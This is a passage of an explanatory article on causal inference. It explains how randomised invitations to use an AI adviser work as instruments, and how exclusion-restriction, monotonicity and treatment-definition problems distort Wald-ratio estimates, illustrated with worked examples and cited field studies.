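# Exclusion-restriction failures when randomised encouragement to use an AI adviser is the instrument

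## Randomised encouragement as an instrument

An AI adviser is a system, usually a chatbot, that recommends an action to someone who then decides whether to take it. Researchers who want to know whether following such advice leaves people better off can rarely force anyone to follow it. Instead, they can randomise access to the adviser, or an invitation to use it, and let people choose whether to use it. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. They treat the invitation as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts who takes a treatment and has no other connection with the outcome, and use its effect to estimate the effect of following the advice. This estimate is valid only if the invitation changes outcomes only through following the advice. This condition is called the exclusion restriction, and randomising the invitation does not guarantee it.

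### Why comparing followers with non-followers misleads

Suppose a university offers its students an AI study adviser that recommends a revision timetable. At the end of term, students who kept to the timetable average 77.5 points on the exam, while those who received the recommendation but ignored it average 55. The timetable probably didn't cause the whole 22.5-point gap. Students who keep to timetables tend to be more organised and work fewer night shifts, so they would probably have scored higher than the others even without the adviser.

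Economists have long presumed that people choose their treatments, and that those who choose a treatment differ from those who don't even before the treatment has any effect, as Imbens (2014) explains in *Instrumental Variables*. In a classic example, people choose hunting or fishing according to which brings them the bigger catch, so different occupations are a sign of different talents. Something similar plausibly holds for advice. A student who expects the timetable to help is more likely to keep to it, so students who follow it may differ from those who don't, both in how well they would have done anyway and in how much it helps them. Adjusting for earlier grades removes only the part of the difference that those grades capture.

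Smoking during pregnancy is a real example of the problem. A Glasgow trial offered pregnant smokers up to £400 to quit. According to *Birth weight differences between those offered financial voucher incentives for verified smoking cessation and control participants*, the babies of women who quit weighed 408 g more on average than the babies of women who kept smoking (3,473 g compared with 3,065 g). But the women who quit may also have smoked less to begin with, or eaten better.

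Researchers cannot ethically assign pregnant women to smoke, so Mary Sexton and Richard Hebel randomised encouragement to quit in a trial published in 1984. Kang (2025) uses the trial as a teaching case in *Causal Inference*. Chance determined which of the 935 pregnant smokers received information, support and practical guidance on top of usual care, and the women then decided for themselves whether to smoke. Babies in the encouraged group weighed 92 g more on average.

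The 92 g is an intention-to-treat (ITT) effect, the difference in average outcome between the group that received the offer and the group that did not. Because a lottery formed the two groups, this difference can be read as the causal effect of encouragement. But the question of interest was about smoking, and the 92 g averages over women whose behaviour the encouragement changed and women whose behaviour it did not. Deriving the effect of quitting from it requires some notation.

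### Potential outcomes and compliance groups

Suppose a lottery decides which students at the university are invited to use the adviser. Z is 1 for invited students and 0 for the others. D is 1 if the student follows, meaning that the student takes the specific action the adviser recommended (here, keeping to the timetable), whether or not the advice caused it. Otherwise D is 0. Y is the exam score. For now, the treatment is following, though researchers could instead count any use of the adviser as the treatment, and that choice matters a good deal.

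Each student has two potential values of D: D(1), what the student would do with an invitation, and D(0), what the student would do without one. Each student also has four potential outcomes Y(d,z), the scores that would result if following were set to d and the invitation to z. For example, Y(1,0) is the score of a student who keeps to the timetable without having had an invitation. Researchers see only one of the four for any student. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993) index the outcome by both treatment and assignment in this way in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, a working paper later published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1996. The notation includes z because the exclusion restriction is a statement about it.

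The pair D(0), D(1) sorts people into four groups.

| Group | D(0) | D(1) | In the study-adviser example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 0 | 1 | Keep to the timetable if invited, and not otherwise |
| Never-takers | 0 | 0 | Don't keep to it either way |
| Always-takers | 1 | 1 | Would have revised on that timetable anyway |
| Defiers | 1 | 0 | Would have revised that way unprompted, but drop it once a machine recommends it |

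Researchers can't sort everyone into these groups, because they never see both D(0) and D(1) for the same person. An invited student who follows might be a complier or an always-taker. But researchers can estimate the size of each group if there are no defiers. The share of invited people who don't follow is the share of never-takers, the share of uninvited people who follow is the share of always-takers, and the rest are compliers. Compliers can be a small minority. For a trial that sent randomly chosen physicians a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu, Imbens estimates that 69.2% of patients were never-takers, 18.9% always-takers and only 11.9% compliers.

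### From the ITT effect to the Wald ratio

Because a lottery assigns Z, invited and uninvited students are alike on average in all their potential values. The ITT effect is therefore

$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = E[\,Y(D(1),1) - Y(D(0),0)\,].$$

Two things change between the two terms on the right: the invitation itself, and whatever the student does in response. The exclusion restriction removes the invitation. If Y(d,1) = Y(d,0), both equal a single number Y(d), and the difference for each student becomes

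$$Y(D(1)) - Y(D(0)) = [D(1) - D(0)] \times [Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

The factor D(1) − D(0) is zero for never-takers and always-takers, whose behaviour the invitation leaves alone. It is 1 for compliers and −1 for defiers. Writing $\pi_c$ and $\pi_d$ for the shares of compliers and defiers,

$$\text{ITT} = \pi_c \, E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid \text{complier}] - \pi_d \, E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid \text{defier}].$$

If there are no defiers, the last term vanishes, and the ITT effect is just the compliers' average gain, diluted by everyone whose behaviour stayed the same. The dilution factor is visible in the data, since

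$$E[D \mid Z=1] - E[D \mid Z=0] = E[D(1) - D(0)] = \pi_c.$$

Dividing undoes the dilution:

$$\frac{\text{ITT}}{\text{following rate if invited} - \text{following rate if not}} = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid \text{complier}].$$

The left side is the Wald ratio, the basic instrumental-variable estimate. The right side is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect of the treatment on compliers. Imbens and Angrist (1994) proved the result and named the LATE in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*.

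In a numerical example, the lottery invites 1,000 of the university's 2,000 students. Of the invited students, 40% keep to the timetable, and none of the uninvited do. So 40% of the students are compliers, 60% are never-takers, and there are no always-takers or defiers. Uninvited students average 60 points and invited students average 64. The ITT effect is therefore 4 points, and the LATE, given by the Wald ratio, is 4 / 0.4 = 10 points.

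We can see why the division works by counting students. The invitations raised the invited group's total score by 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 points. Under the exclusion restriction, the 600 invited students who didn't keep to the timetable scored exactly what they would have scored uninvited, so the whole gain came from the 400 who did, an average of 10 points each.

The same arithmetic explains the misleading gap of 22.5 points. The invited never-takers average 55, and the lottery and the exclusion restriction together imply that the uninvited never-takers do too. The uninvited group as a whole averages 60, so its compliers must average 67.5 (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 67.5 = 60). Compliers therefore average 12.5 points more than never-takers even without the timetable, and the timetable adds another 10, which gives the gap of 22.5.

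This estimate depends on the 600 having gained nothing from the invitation. If the invitation had raised their scores too, the division would have included those gains in the timetable's estimated effect.

*Financial Rewards for Smoking Cessation During Pregnancy and Birth Weight*, a meta-analysis, pooled eight trials with 2,351 participants and found that babies in the groups offered rewards weighed 46.3 g more on average. An analysis of six of those trials estimated a gain of 206 g (95% confidence interval −69 g to 481 g) for the babies of women who stopped smoking because of the rewards. That is about half the 408 g difference between quitters and smokers in Glasgow, and a smaller effect is expected if quitters had advantages to begin with. But the interval contains both 408 and zero, so these trials don't settle how much of the Glasgow difference is due to selection.

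Wide intervals are normal here because dividing by a small number inflates the noise along with the estimate. With 40% compliers, both the ITT estimate and its standard error grow by a factor of about 2.5. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) concludes that the Wald ratio therefore carries, in some sense, the same qualitative information as the ITT effect, since the two are distinguishable from zero in roughly the same cases. The ratio adds an attribution of the effect to following the advice rather than to the invitation, which is justified by the exclusion restriction and not by the data.

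Whether the LATE is worth knowing is also disputed. The invitation determines who the compliers are, so a pushier invitation could change the LATE even if the adviser stayed the same. The economist Angus Deaton found it "hard to make any sense of the LATE." Imbens replies by analogy that a researcher whose medical trial happened to enrol only men should report the result for men and admit the limitation rather than discard the trial. He concedes that compliers are a slightly worse case, since nobody can say for certain who they are. For AI advice, Imbens's answer seems about right, at least when the decision is whether to send more invitations of the same kind.

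### The four assumptions

The derivation used four assumptions, and they differ a lot in how a researcher can come by them.

Independence means that Z is unrelated to all the potential values Y(d,z), D(0) and D(1). Of the four assumptions, it is the only one that randomisation guarantees, and it is enough on its own to give the ITT effect a causal interpretation.

Relevance means that the invitation changes how many people follow the advice, so the denominator of the Wald ratio isn't zero. Researchers can check this by comparing the rates of following in the two groups. In practice the difference needs to be fairly large. In simulations in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the distribution of the estimates is far from normal when only 20% or 10% of people are compliers, which makes the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Researchers will have this problem if most people ignore the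 adviser.

Monotonicity means that D(1) ≥ D(0) for everyone, so there are no defiers. The design guarantees this when the experimenter can withhold the treatment from the uninvited, because then D(0) = 0. An experimenter cannot withhold a revision timetable, because a student might think of it alone. In such cases monotonicity needs an argument. Imbens considers it plausible whenever the instrument works as an incentive, since it then fails only for people who respond perversely. Perverse responses seem less far-fetched with AI advice than with flu letters, because some people distrust the source enough to do the opposite.

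de Chaisemartin (2017) warns that when there are defiers, the estimate is only a weighted difference between the effect on compliers and the effect on defiers, which could be very misleading. Suppose 50% of students are compliers who gain 10 points from the timetable and 10% are defiers who would gain 30. The ITT effect is 5 − 3 = 2 points, the difference in following rates is 0.4, and the Wald ratio is 5, although every complier and defier gains at least 10. The bias is small when defiers are few relative to compliers and the two groups' gains are not very different.

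Monotonicity is harder to defend when the lottery chooses between two advisers than when it chooses between an adviser and nothing. Imbens and Angrist give the example of a social programme whose applicants go to one of two officials. One official may admit more people overall but still turn away someone the other would have admitted. Likewise, one adviser may persuade more people to take some action, while a few people would take it only on the other's advice.

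### What the exclusion restriction forbids

The fourth assumption is exclusion. For every person, and for both values of d,

$$Y(d,1) = Y(d,0).$$

For d = 0, this means that a student who doesn't keep to the timetable gets the same exam score with or without an invitation. For d = 1, it means that a student who does keep to the timetable gets the same score whether or not an invitation prompted them to. The invitation can affect scores only by changing whether students keep to the timetable, and not by any other route, such as reminding them that the exam is close or raising their confidence so that they work harder in general.

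A lottery can't guarantee exclusion. It makes the two groups alike when the invitations go out, but exclusion concerns what the invitations do afterwards. Even in a flawless lottery, the invitation can raise exam scores without changing use of the adviser. Imbens and Angrist state that random assignment of the instrument doesn't guarantee their condition, which requires Z to be independent of Y(0) and Y(1), potential outcomes indexed only by treatment. That condition combines independence and exclusion, and Imbens later noted as a drawback that it leaves the role of randomisation unclear. Writing potential outcomes as Y(d,z) lets us state independence as a condition on who gets which z, and exclusion as the condition that z doesn't affect the outcome once d is fixed.

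Researchers also can't verify the exclusion restriction for each person. As Kang points out, they would need to observe both Y(d,1) and Y(d,0), the same person's outcomes with and without the invitation when AI use is fixed at d, and they can only observe one of these. The assumption constrains the data, so a severe enough violation can be detected, but data that satisfy those constraints don't establish that the assumption holds.

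The case for exclusion has to come from knowledge of the setting, and Imbens recommends making it separately for each compliance group. In the flu trial, the always-takers are patients who would get the vaccine with or without the letter, presumably because they are at higher risk. A physician who receives the letter might also tell these patients to stay away from sick people, and then the letter affects their health other than through the vaccine. Exclusion seems more plausible for the never-takers, because a physician who didn't think the risk high enough to press for a vaccination probably didn't do anything else about it either.

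With an AI adviser, the never-takers look like the harder case. A student can accept the invitation, spend an hour talking through the course material with the adviser, and then ignore the timetable. D is 0 for that student, and exclusion requires that the hour had no effect on the exam result. Sexton and Hebel's trial has a similar weakness if D records only whether a woman smoked. A woman who cut down from twenty cigarettes a day to five would still count as a smoker, but her baby might well weigh more because of the encouragement.

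Compliers raise a subtler difficulty, because for them the invitation and following always move together. The lottery only ever reveals their scores with both or with neither, and the difference between these splits into two parts:

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = [\,Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)\,] + [\,Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\,].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the invitation on someone who keeps to the timetable anyway, and the second is the effect of the timetable without an invitation. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also gives a weaker exclusion restriction that covers only always-takers and never-takers. This version is enough to justify the division, but the result is the compliers' average of the sum of the two brackets. Reading it as the effect of following the timetable alone requires the first bracket to be zero on average for compliers too, and nothing in their behaviour can show whether it is.

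Imbens calls exclusion the most critical of the instrumental-variable assumptions and typically the most controversial. He says that design ensures it only in double-blind, single-dose, placebo-controlled trials, where neither patient nor doctor knows who got what. An encouragement design lacks this protection because an invitation works only if its recipient notices it. The restriction, Y(d,1) = Y(d,0), also depends on how the treatment d is defined. An hour of conversation with the adviser breaks the restriction if d means following the timetable, but is part of the treatment if d means using the adviser.

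## Using the adviser and following its recommendation as different treatments

Several things happen between an invitation and an exam result. The student receives the invitation (Z) and may open the adviser (use, U). The adviser then sends messages. Part of what it sends is the recommendation, r, which in the running example is the revision timetable. Everything else in the messages is s: explanations of the course material, practice questions, reassurance, a remark about which topics tend to come up. The student decides whether to keep to the timetable (following, D) and eventually gets a score (Y). As a diagram,

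$$Z \rightarrow U \rightarrow (r, s) \rightarrow D \rightarrow Y, \qquad \text{and also} \qquad s \rightarrow Y.$$

The extra arrow from s to Y violates the exclusion restriction. The restriction does allow s to affect Y through the decision, D, as when an adviser explains the timetable well and so gets more students to keep to it. But a student who understands a topic because the adviser explained it will do better in the exam whether or not they keep to the timetable.

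Let a student's score be Y(d, s), where d is whether the student follows the recommended timetable and s describes the conversation with the adviser, with s = 0 if there was none. If the treatment is following the recommendation, exclusion requires Y(d, s) = Y(d, 0), so the conversation can affect the score only through whether the student follows the timetable. If the treatment is using the adviser, exclusion has the much weaker requirement that the invitation affects scores only by getting students to use the adviser.

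*Causal mediation with instrumental variables* (2021) describes the general form of this structure, in which an instrument shifts an exposure, the exposure shifts an intermediate variable, and both the exposure and the intermediate variable affect the outcome. The instrument is valid for the total effect of the exposure but not for the effect of the intermediate variable, because the exposure also affects the outcome by other routes. The paper's second model therefore adds a separate instrument for the intermediate variable. In the study-adviser example, the invitation is an instrument for using the adviser, and following the recommendation would need a separate lottery as its instrument.

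Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 invited students use the adviser, nobody else can use it, and 400 of the 800 keep to the timetable. The ITT effect is still 4 points, so the estimate for use is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points per user, compared with the earlier 10 points per follower. Now suppose the conversation adds 2.5 points for every user, and the timetable adds another 5 points for everyone who keeps to it. The conversations then add 800 × 2.5 = 2,000 points in total and the timetable adds 400 × 5 = 2,000, which together make up the 4,000 points that the invitations added. The estimate for use is correct because the average user gained 5 points, but the estimate for following, 10 points, is twice the true effect of the timetable.

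Students' compliance groups also depend on how researchers define the treatment. The 400 students who talked to the adviser and ignored the timetable are compliers if the treatment is using the adviser, but never-takers if it is following the recommendation. *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) makes this point about compliance groups in general, and advises researchers to define the treatment before they test the instrument.

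### Recommendations as instruments

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, treat the recommendation itself as the instrument, instead of an invitation to use the adviser. In their main example, an algorithm uses an applicant's file to recommend hiring, recommend not hiring, or make no recommendation. A hiring manager makes the decision and may have information about the applicant that the algorithm lacks. Because the recommendation depends on the file, all their instrumental-variable statements are conditional on its contents.

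Their exclusion assumption is that

$$Y_f(d, r) = Y(d)$$

for every decision d, every recommendation r and every rule f that the algorithm might use to produce recommendations. Once the manager has decided, it makes no difference to the outcome what the algorithm recommended. McLaughlin and Spiess also state when this fails. It fails if the recommendation changes how someone carries out a decision, or if the action has dimensions that a yes/no variable leaves out, such as effort or timing. Both failures are easy to imagine with a revision timetable. A student who has heard why the timetable spaces topics apart may concentrate harder in each session, and another may start a week earlier. D is 1 for both of them, just as it is for a student who goes through the motions.

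Under the framework, s can affect the manager's decision, D, in many ways. The manager's response may depend on the whole rule, how someone has explained it, the interface and past experience with the algorithm. All of these may change D, but they can affect Y only through D.

How plausible exclusion is depends on how the outcome is produced. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The researchers know every applicant's ability, so they can calculate the outcome from the applicant and the decision alone, and exclusion holds by construction. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) imposes the same restriction, as is standard practice, and gives the example of an algorithm whose diagnosis may influence how a doctor treats a patient. Exclusion is less secure there than in a simulated task, but the doctor receives the recommendation and the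 patient experiences the outcome, which rules out many of the other routes by which the recommendation could affect the outcome.

Even with that separation, the exclusion restriction can fail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave judges risk scores in randomly chosen bail hearings. It assumes that arrestees didn't know whether the judge had seen a score. The recorded decision, D, was whether to require cash bail. Judges could also order monitoring or drug testing, or tell the arrestee to stay away from someone, but the analysis leaves out these conditions. If a high score led a judge to add monitoring without changing D, the arrestee might still behave differently.

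A chatbot that advises students, patients or savers talks directly to the person whose outcome the researcher measures, so there is no second person to keep uninformed. In these settings, s is also usually far longer than r.

### Yes/no treatments that stand for a graded exposure

Part of the problem is that D records too little. Students can keep to a timetable closely or loosely, and can talk to an adviser for two minutes or two hours. Rose and Shem-Tov (2023), in *On Recoding Ordered Treatments as Binary Indicators*, work out what the Wald ratio estimates when researchers turn a graded treatment into an indicator for any treatment at all. If the instrument never reduces anyone's treatment, the ratio equals

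$$G_{\text{none}\to\text{some}} + G_{\text{some}\to\text{more}} \times \frac{\text{share moved from some to more}}{\text{share moved from none to some}},$$

where G is the average gain in each group. The group that moves from some treatment to more counts as treated either way, so it adds to the ITT effect and not to the denominator. In their example, researchers use an indicator for any prison sentence, and the instrument also lengthens the sentences of people who would have gone to prison regardless. Those people's outcomes change although their recorded treatment doesn't, which is a failure of exclusion.

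Dividing the ITT effect by the rise in any use can give a figure larger than the average gain in any group. Suppose the adviser is open to the public and an invitation moves 40% of students from no use to some, with an average gain of 5 points. Another 20% would have used it a little anyway and now use it more, gaining 3 points. The ITT effect is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 points and the rate of any use rises by 0.4, so the ratio is 6.5 points.

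The recoding is harmless if the instrument changes treatment only for people who would otherwise have had none, a condition Rose and Shem-Tov call "extensive margin compliers only". This holds whenever people without the offer can't get the treatment. For the treatment "any use", it holds if a university blocks uninvited students from using its adviser. The Wald ratio is then an average effect over people who ended up with different amounts of use. Researchers can also recover the average outcome of the people moved to each amount, but they can only bound the effect of each amount.

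Rose and Shem-Tov apply this to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which randomised low-income people's access to Medicaid, a public insurance programme. The people who stayed on Medicaid longest used the most health care and reported the worst health. Sicker people have more reason to stay insured, so this pattern doesn't show that long coverage harms health. Likewise, students who talk to an adviser for hours may be the ones struggling most.

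The condition helps less when following is the treatment. A university can't stop an uninvited student from revising on roughly the recommended schedule, so an invitation may move some students from following it loosely to following it closely. More fundamentally, s isn't a larger dose of following. A student who talks to the adviser for an hour and ignores the timetable hasn't followed it at all, however finely the researcher measures following.

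### The choice of threshold in a classroom experiment

The condition also depends on counting any use at all as treatment. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) set a higher threshold in *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*. They randomised 759 MBA students in a strategy course to prepare for two of ten class sessions with a voice-based AI discussion partner, which argued against the student's position on a question about the case. Students could use it only for their two assigned cases. In each session, between 92% and 99% of the assigned students held at least one conversation, but only 38% to 67% held one of ten minutes or more. The researchers called these longer conversations "qualifying use" and used the random assignment as an instrument for it.

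This study concerns use, since the AI partner didn't recommend any action to follow, but it shows what happens when the definition of treatment omits part of the exposure. The exclusion restriction now requires that assignment affect class participation only through conversations of at least ten minutes, so an eight-minute conversation that helps a student speak up violates it. Wang and colleagues list shorter conversations, reminders and changes in other preparation as possible violations, and partly for this reason they repeat the analysis with lower thresholds.

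A second assignment raised voluntary contributions by 0.112 per later class session. That ITT effect doesn't depend on the threshold, but the instrumental-variable estimate does:

| Shortest conversation that counts | Effect of second assignment on the rate of qualifying use | Estimated effect of a second qualifying use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.920 | 0.122 |
| 6 minutes | 0.848 | 0.134 |
| 8 minutes | 0.689 | 0.169 |
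| 10 minutes | 0.527 | 0.227 |

Simple division nearly reproduces the estimates in the last column: 0.112 / 0.920 = 0.122 and 0.112 / 0.527 = 0.213. (The match isn't exact because the published model estimates the effects of both assignments together.) The larger estimate for ten-minute conversations therefore doesn't show that longer conversations help more. If every conversation of at least four minutes added exactly 0.122 contributions, the ten-minute estimate would still be about 0.21, because the calculation attributes the shorter conversations' effects to the longer ones.

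Wang and colleagues point out that the estimate is positive and statistically significant at every threshold, but this is limited reassurance because every estimate takes its significance from the same ITT effect. The threshold does change the size of the headline result. The paper reports that a second use raises participation by about 31% (0.227 divided by the average of 0.73 contributions per session), but with the four-minute threshold the figure would be about 17%. The lower figure seems safer because it assumes only that the shortest conversations had no effect, though the reminders could still have had an effect of their own. The 31% is also only the additional effect of a second use, and the estimated effect of both uses together, 0.168 contributions, isn't distinguishable from zero.

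### Treatments made of several parts

Counting every conversation, however short, would remove the threshold problem, but the treatment would still be a mixture. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study treatments that are sums of parts the researcher doesn't observe, such as years of education or calories eaten. Suppose the treatment is $A = \sum_j \alpha_j A_j$, the instrument raises part j by $\delta_j$, and each unit of part j raises the outcome by $\beta_j$. With linear effects, the instrumental-variable estimate converges on

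$$\beta_{IV} = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j \delta_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j \delta_j}.$$

The $\delta_j$ in this formula depend on the instrument, so two valid-looking instruments can give different estimates for the same treatment. Suppose the treatment is minutes of adviser use, and a minute of explanation adds 0.2 exam points while a minute of planning adds 0.05. An invitation that leads students to spend 30 minutes on explanations and 10 on planning gives (6 + 0.5) / 40 = 0.16 points per minute. An invitation that reverses the proportions gives (2 + 1.5) / 40 = 0.09. Both figures are correct for their own mix of uses, so the effect of a minute of use has no single value.

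Tsao and colleagues describe two conditions under which the estimate keeps its usual meaning. The first, proportional aggregation, is that all the parts have the same effect per unit of the total, so it doesn't matter how students spend their minutes. The second is that whoever acts on the estimate changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument did. They call this an instrument-tuned intervention and consider it highly contrived. That seems too harsh for encouragement designs, because a university that sends the same invitation to next year's students would probably reproduce the proportions quite well. But that university could answer its question with the ITT effect and wouldn't need the ratio.

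Tsao and colleagues also prove that this problem can be indistinguishable in the data from a failed exclusion restriction. If all the relationships are linear and the errors are normally distributed, a model with a mixed treatment and no direct effect of the instrument produces exactly the same data as a model with a single treatment and a direct effect. This holds even if the researcher could observe the confounder, the hidden variable that affects both treatment and outcome. The proof covers continuous treatments, and they leave discrete ones to future work, so it doesn't strictly apply to a yes/no variable such as D. Their practical advice still applies. A defence of exclusion should rule out direct effects and also explain why the treatment isn't a mixture, or why the mixture doesn't matter.

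### Calling the whole package the treatment

An obvious reply is that r and s need not be separated, because the university is deciding whether to provide the adviser as a package. On this view, the invitation is a reasonable instrument for using the adviser, and any improvement in exam scores through s counts as a benefit of the package.

The reply is right about validity. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, reach a similar conclusion about experiments in which people talk to AI systems. If researchers randomise which conversational system people get, they can estimate the effect of deploying one system rather than another without knowing what people and systems said to each other. These effects are usually the easiest to identify, but they are also the most aggregated, because they describe what happens under a system and not how it happens.

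Fresh and Shin divide a conversation into the feature a researcher has measured and everything else that affects the outcome, which is close to the division between r and s. The two vary together. A chatbot designed to be civil may also seem more expert and keep people talking for longer, so any benefit may not come from its civility. The combination of features also differs from person to person, since users help to write the conversation. In their example, a therapist assigned to a rude chatbot steers it towards politeness, while an internet troll assigned to the same chatbot escalates. The combination can also change over time if the developer updates the system or the system learns from earlier users, and the estimate may then apply to a combination that no longer exists.

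The university can't tell from the package estimate whether the recommended action was any good. The table shows three possibilities for the 800 students who used the adviser, 400 of whom followed its timetable.

| Value of the conversation to each user | Value of the timetable to each follower | Total gain | Estimate for use | Estimate for following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4,000 | 5 | 10 |
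| 2.5 | 5 | 4,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 7.5 | −5 | 4,000 | 5 | 10 |

In the bottom row, the timetable makes scores worse, but the adviser still looks successful because its explanations are so useful. The average scores of users, followers and uninvited students can be the same in all three rows, because researchers don't know how well the followers would have done on their own. The estimated effect of using the adviser is correct in every row, but the estimated effect of following its recommendation is correct only in the top row and has the wrong sign in the bottom row.

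The three rows are equivalent for a university choosing between this adviser and none. They differ for a student who already has the timetable and is deciding whether to keep to it, for anyone checking whether the adviser gives good recommendations, and for a university that wants to save money by closing the adviser and posting its timetable online. If the same 400 students kept to the posted timetable, they would gain 10 points each in the top row and lose 5 each in the bottom row.

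## Effects of the invitation itself

In the study-adviser example so far, the invitation has raised scores only by getting students to open the adviser, so the estimate for use has been correct. But students can also act on what an invitation says without opening the adviser. Suppose the university's email gives the exam date and advises students to spread out their revision, which adds 1 point to every invited student's score. Then 1,000 of the 4,000 points the invitations added came from the email's contents. The 800 users gained an average of 3,000 / 800 = 3.75 points from the adviser, but the Wald ratio is still 5.

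When use of the adviser is the treatment, the extra point is the direct effect of the invitation, δ, which is how much an invitation changes a student's score when use stays the same. This effect can differ between students and can be negative. The table lists some likely channels.

| Channel | Whom it probably reaches | Effect on the ITT |
|---|---|---|
| Study tips in the invitation | Everyone who reads it: never-takers, always-takers and compliers | Raises it |
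| Attention drawn to the exam | Everyone who reads it, especially students who haven't started revising | Raises it, perhaps at the expense of other subjects |
| Expectation of help | Mostly compliers, since always-takers expect help anyway and never-takers may not want it | Raises it if confidence improves performance |
| Effort relaxed because help is at hand | Compliers, and never-takers who mean to use the adviser but never do | Lowers it |
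| Disappointment at not being invited | Mostly uninvited compliers, who would have used the adviser | Raises it, by lowering uninvited scores |

Tips and reminders should affect never-takers too, so researchers can sometimes look for their effects in that group, for example among workers who never used an AI assistant. The effects of expectation and disappointment are harder to detect because they occur mostly among compliers, who use the adviser if and only if they are invited.

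### Two sets of emails in an econometrics course

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) ran two encouragement experiments in the same course, which allows a comparison of two invitations to use the same adviser. The adviser was GPT-UAI, an assistant Gallegos built on ChatGPT from ten semesters of materials for an undergraduate econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. About 300 students took part in each experiment. All of them could reach the assistant through the course website, so the emailed invitations encouraged use but didn't control access.

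Before the midterm, a random third of the students received three emails. The first gave a link to the assistant, the second showed a sample question with its answer, and the third, on the morning of the exam, reminded students of the 6 p.m. start and linked to a short instructional video. Before the final exam, a new lottery chose about half of the students to receive three emails about how to use the assistant, with prompts to paste in. One prompt asked for step-by-step tutoring without final answers, another for practice questions with corrections, and the third for a worked solution followed by a check for mistakes.

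| | First emails (midterm) | Second emails (final exam) |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Use in the control group | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Rise in use, in percentage points | 11.2 (6.1) | 10.9 (5.9) |
| Rise in exam grade, in standard deviations | 0.053 (0.116) | 0.218 (0.100) |
| Wald ratio, in standard deviations per additional user | about 0.5 | about 2.0 |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. The effect on final grades is statistically significant, but the effect on midterm grades is not. Gallegos reports the first ratio as 0.477, with a standard error of 1.044. The second is calculated here by dividing 0.218 by 0.109, because his own estimate for the final exam uses a different treatment.

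The second ratio is about four times the first, though the two should be similar if "use" were a single channel with about the same benefit for each additional user. The second is also implausibly large, since it would take an average student from 4.3 to about 6.2 on the course's seven-point scale after a few emails in the last two days before the exam. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, estimate a gain of 0.41 standard deviations per user on a test taken straight after studying with AI.

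Part of the explanation may be that the second emails changed how students used the assistant. The share who reported using it fully as a tutor rose by about 12 percentage points from 34%, and its average usefulness rating rose by 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. Nearly half of the students were always-takers, who would have used the assistant without the emails. If they started using it better, their gains inflated the ratio, as longer prison sentences did in Rose and Shem-Tov's example. Spread over the roughly 60% of emailed students who used the assistant, the gain is a believable 0.218 / 0.596 = 0.37 standard deviations each. So the assistant could account for the whole improvement, and treating use as yes or no would still give the wrong estimate.

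The emails could have helped even students who never opened GPT-UAI. The second set named topics to practise, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and probit and logit models, which a student could have studied from a textbook. The prompts would also have worked in other chatbots, and 95% of the control group already used at least one general AI tool for studying. Among business students, whose final exam had two parts, the emails raised scores by 5.0 points on the open-response questions and by only 0.35 on the multiple-choice ones. This fits the emails' emphasis on step-by-step reasoning, but students could have practised that without GPT-UAI.

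In Gallegos's main instrumental-variable estimate for the final exam, the treatment is exposure to the guidance, whether by email or through a classmate, rather than use of the assistant. The emails raised exposure by 58 percentage points, and the estimated effect is 0.39 standard deviations per exposed student. He defends the exclusion restriction by arguing that the emails mainly gave information about the assistant or how to use it, and introduced no new course content. He also acknowledges that they may have influenced study behaviour directly, so he interprets the estimate as the effect of the guidance package rather than of any single behaviour.

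That interpretation seems right for the second set of emails. It helps less with the first set, where the treatment is awareness of the assistant or, in an appendix, use of it. The sample answer in those emails explained how to interpret the constant in a regression. This presumably wasn't new to the students, but a reminder the day before an exam can still earn them a mark.

The gap between the two ratios is weak evidence, though. Since the rises in use are almost identical, comparing the ratios amounts to comparing the effects on grades. Those differ by 0.165 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.15 if the two estimates are independent, so the difference could easily be chance. Each rise in use is also less than two standard errors from zero, and use was self-reported in a survey stapled to the exam. The final exam mattered more for passing the course, which students needed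 to enter the master's stage of their degree, so they may have taken any advice more seriously. The second emails may also have led different students to start using the assistant than the first did, and those students may have had more to gain.

### Changing the wording

Wording can also put people off. Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, points to psychological research on reactance, the tendency to resist being told what to do, and suggests that it may be especially common with AI systems. He proposes running two differently worded encouragements in parallel and calculating

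$$\frac{\text{ITT}_1 - \text{ITT}_2}{\text{change in take-up}_1 - \text{change in take-up}_2}.$$

Suppose one wording produces at least as many compliers as the other and no more defiers, and the two wordings differ in at least one of these numbers. Then this ratio is a weighted average of the effects on compliers and defiers, with no negative weights. This requires a strong form of the exclusion restriction, under which neither the invitation nor its wording affects the outcome directly.

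Suppose wording 1 directly adds δ₁ points to everyone's score and wording 2 adds δ₂. The numerator of the estimate then gains δ₁ − δ₂. A reminder of the exam date that appears in both versions cancels out, but the effect of a study tip that appears in only one remains, and dividing by the difference in use can magnify it. If the version with the tip raises use by 40 percentage points and the other by 30, a tip worth 1 point adds 1 / 0.1 = 10 points to the estimate. Researchers who vary the wording should therefore change the tone and keep the information the same, though even tone might affect how hard people work.

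### Believing that an AI is helping

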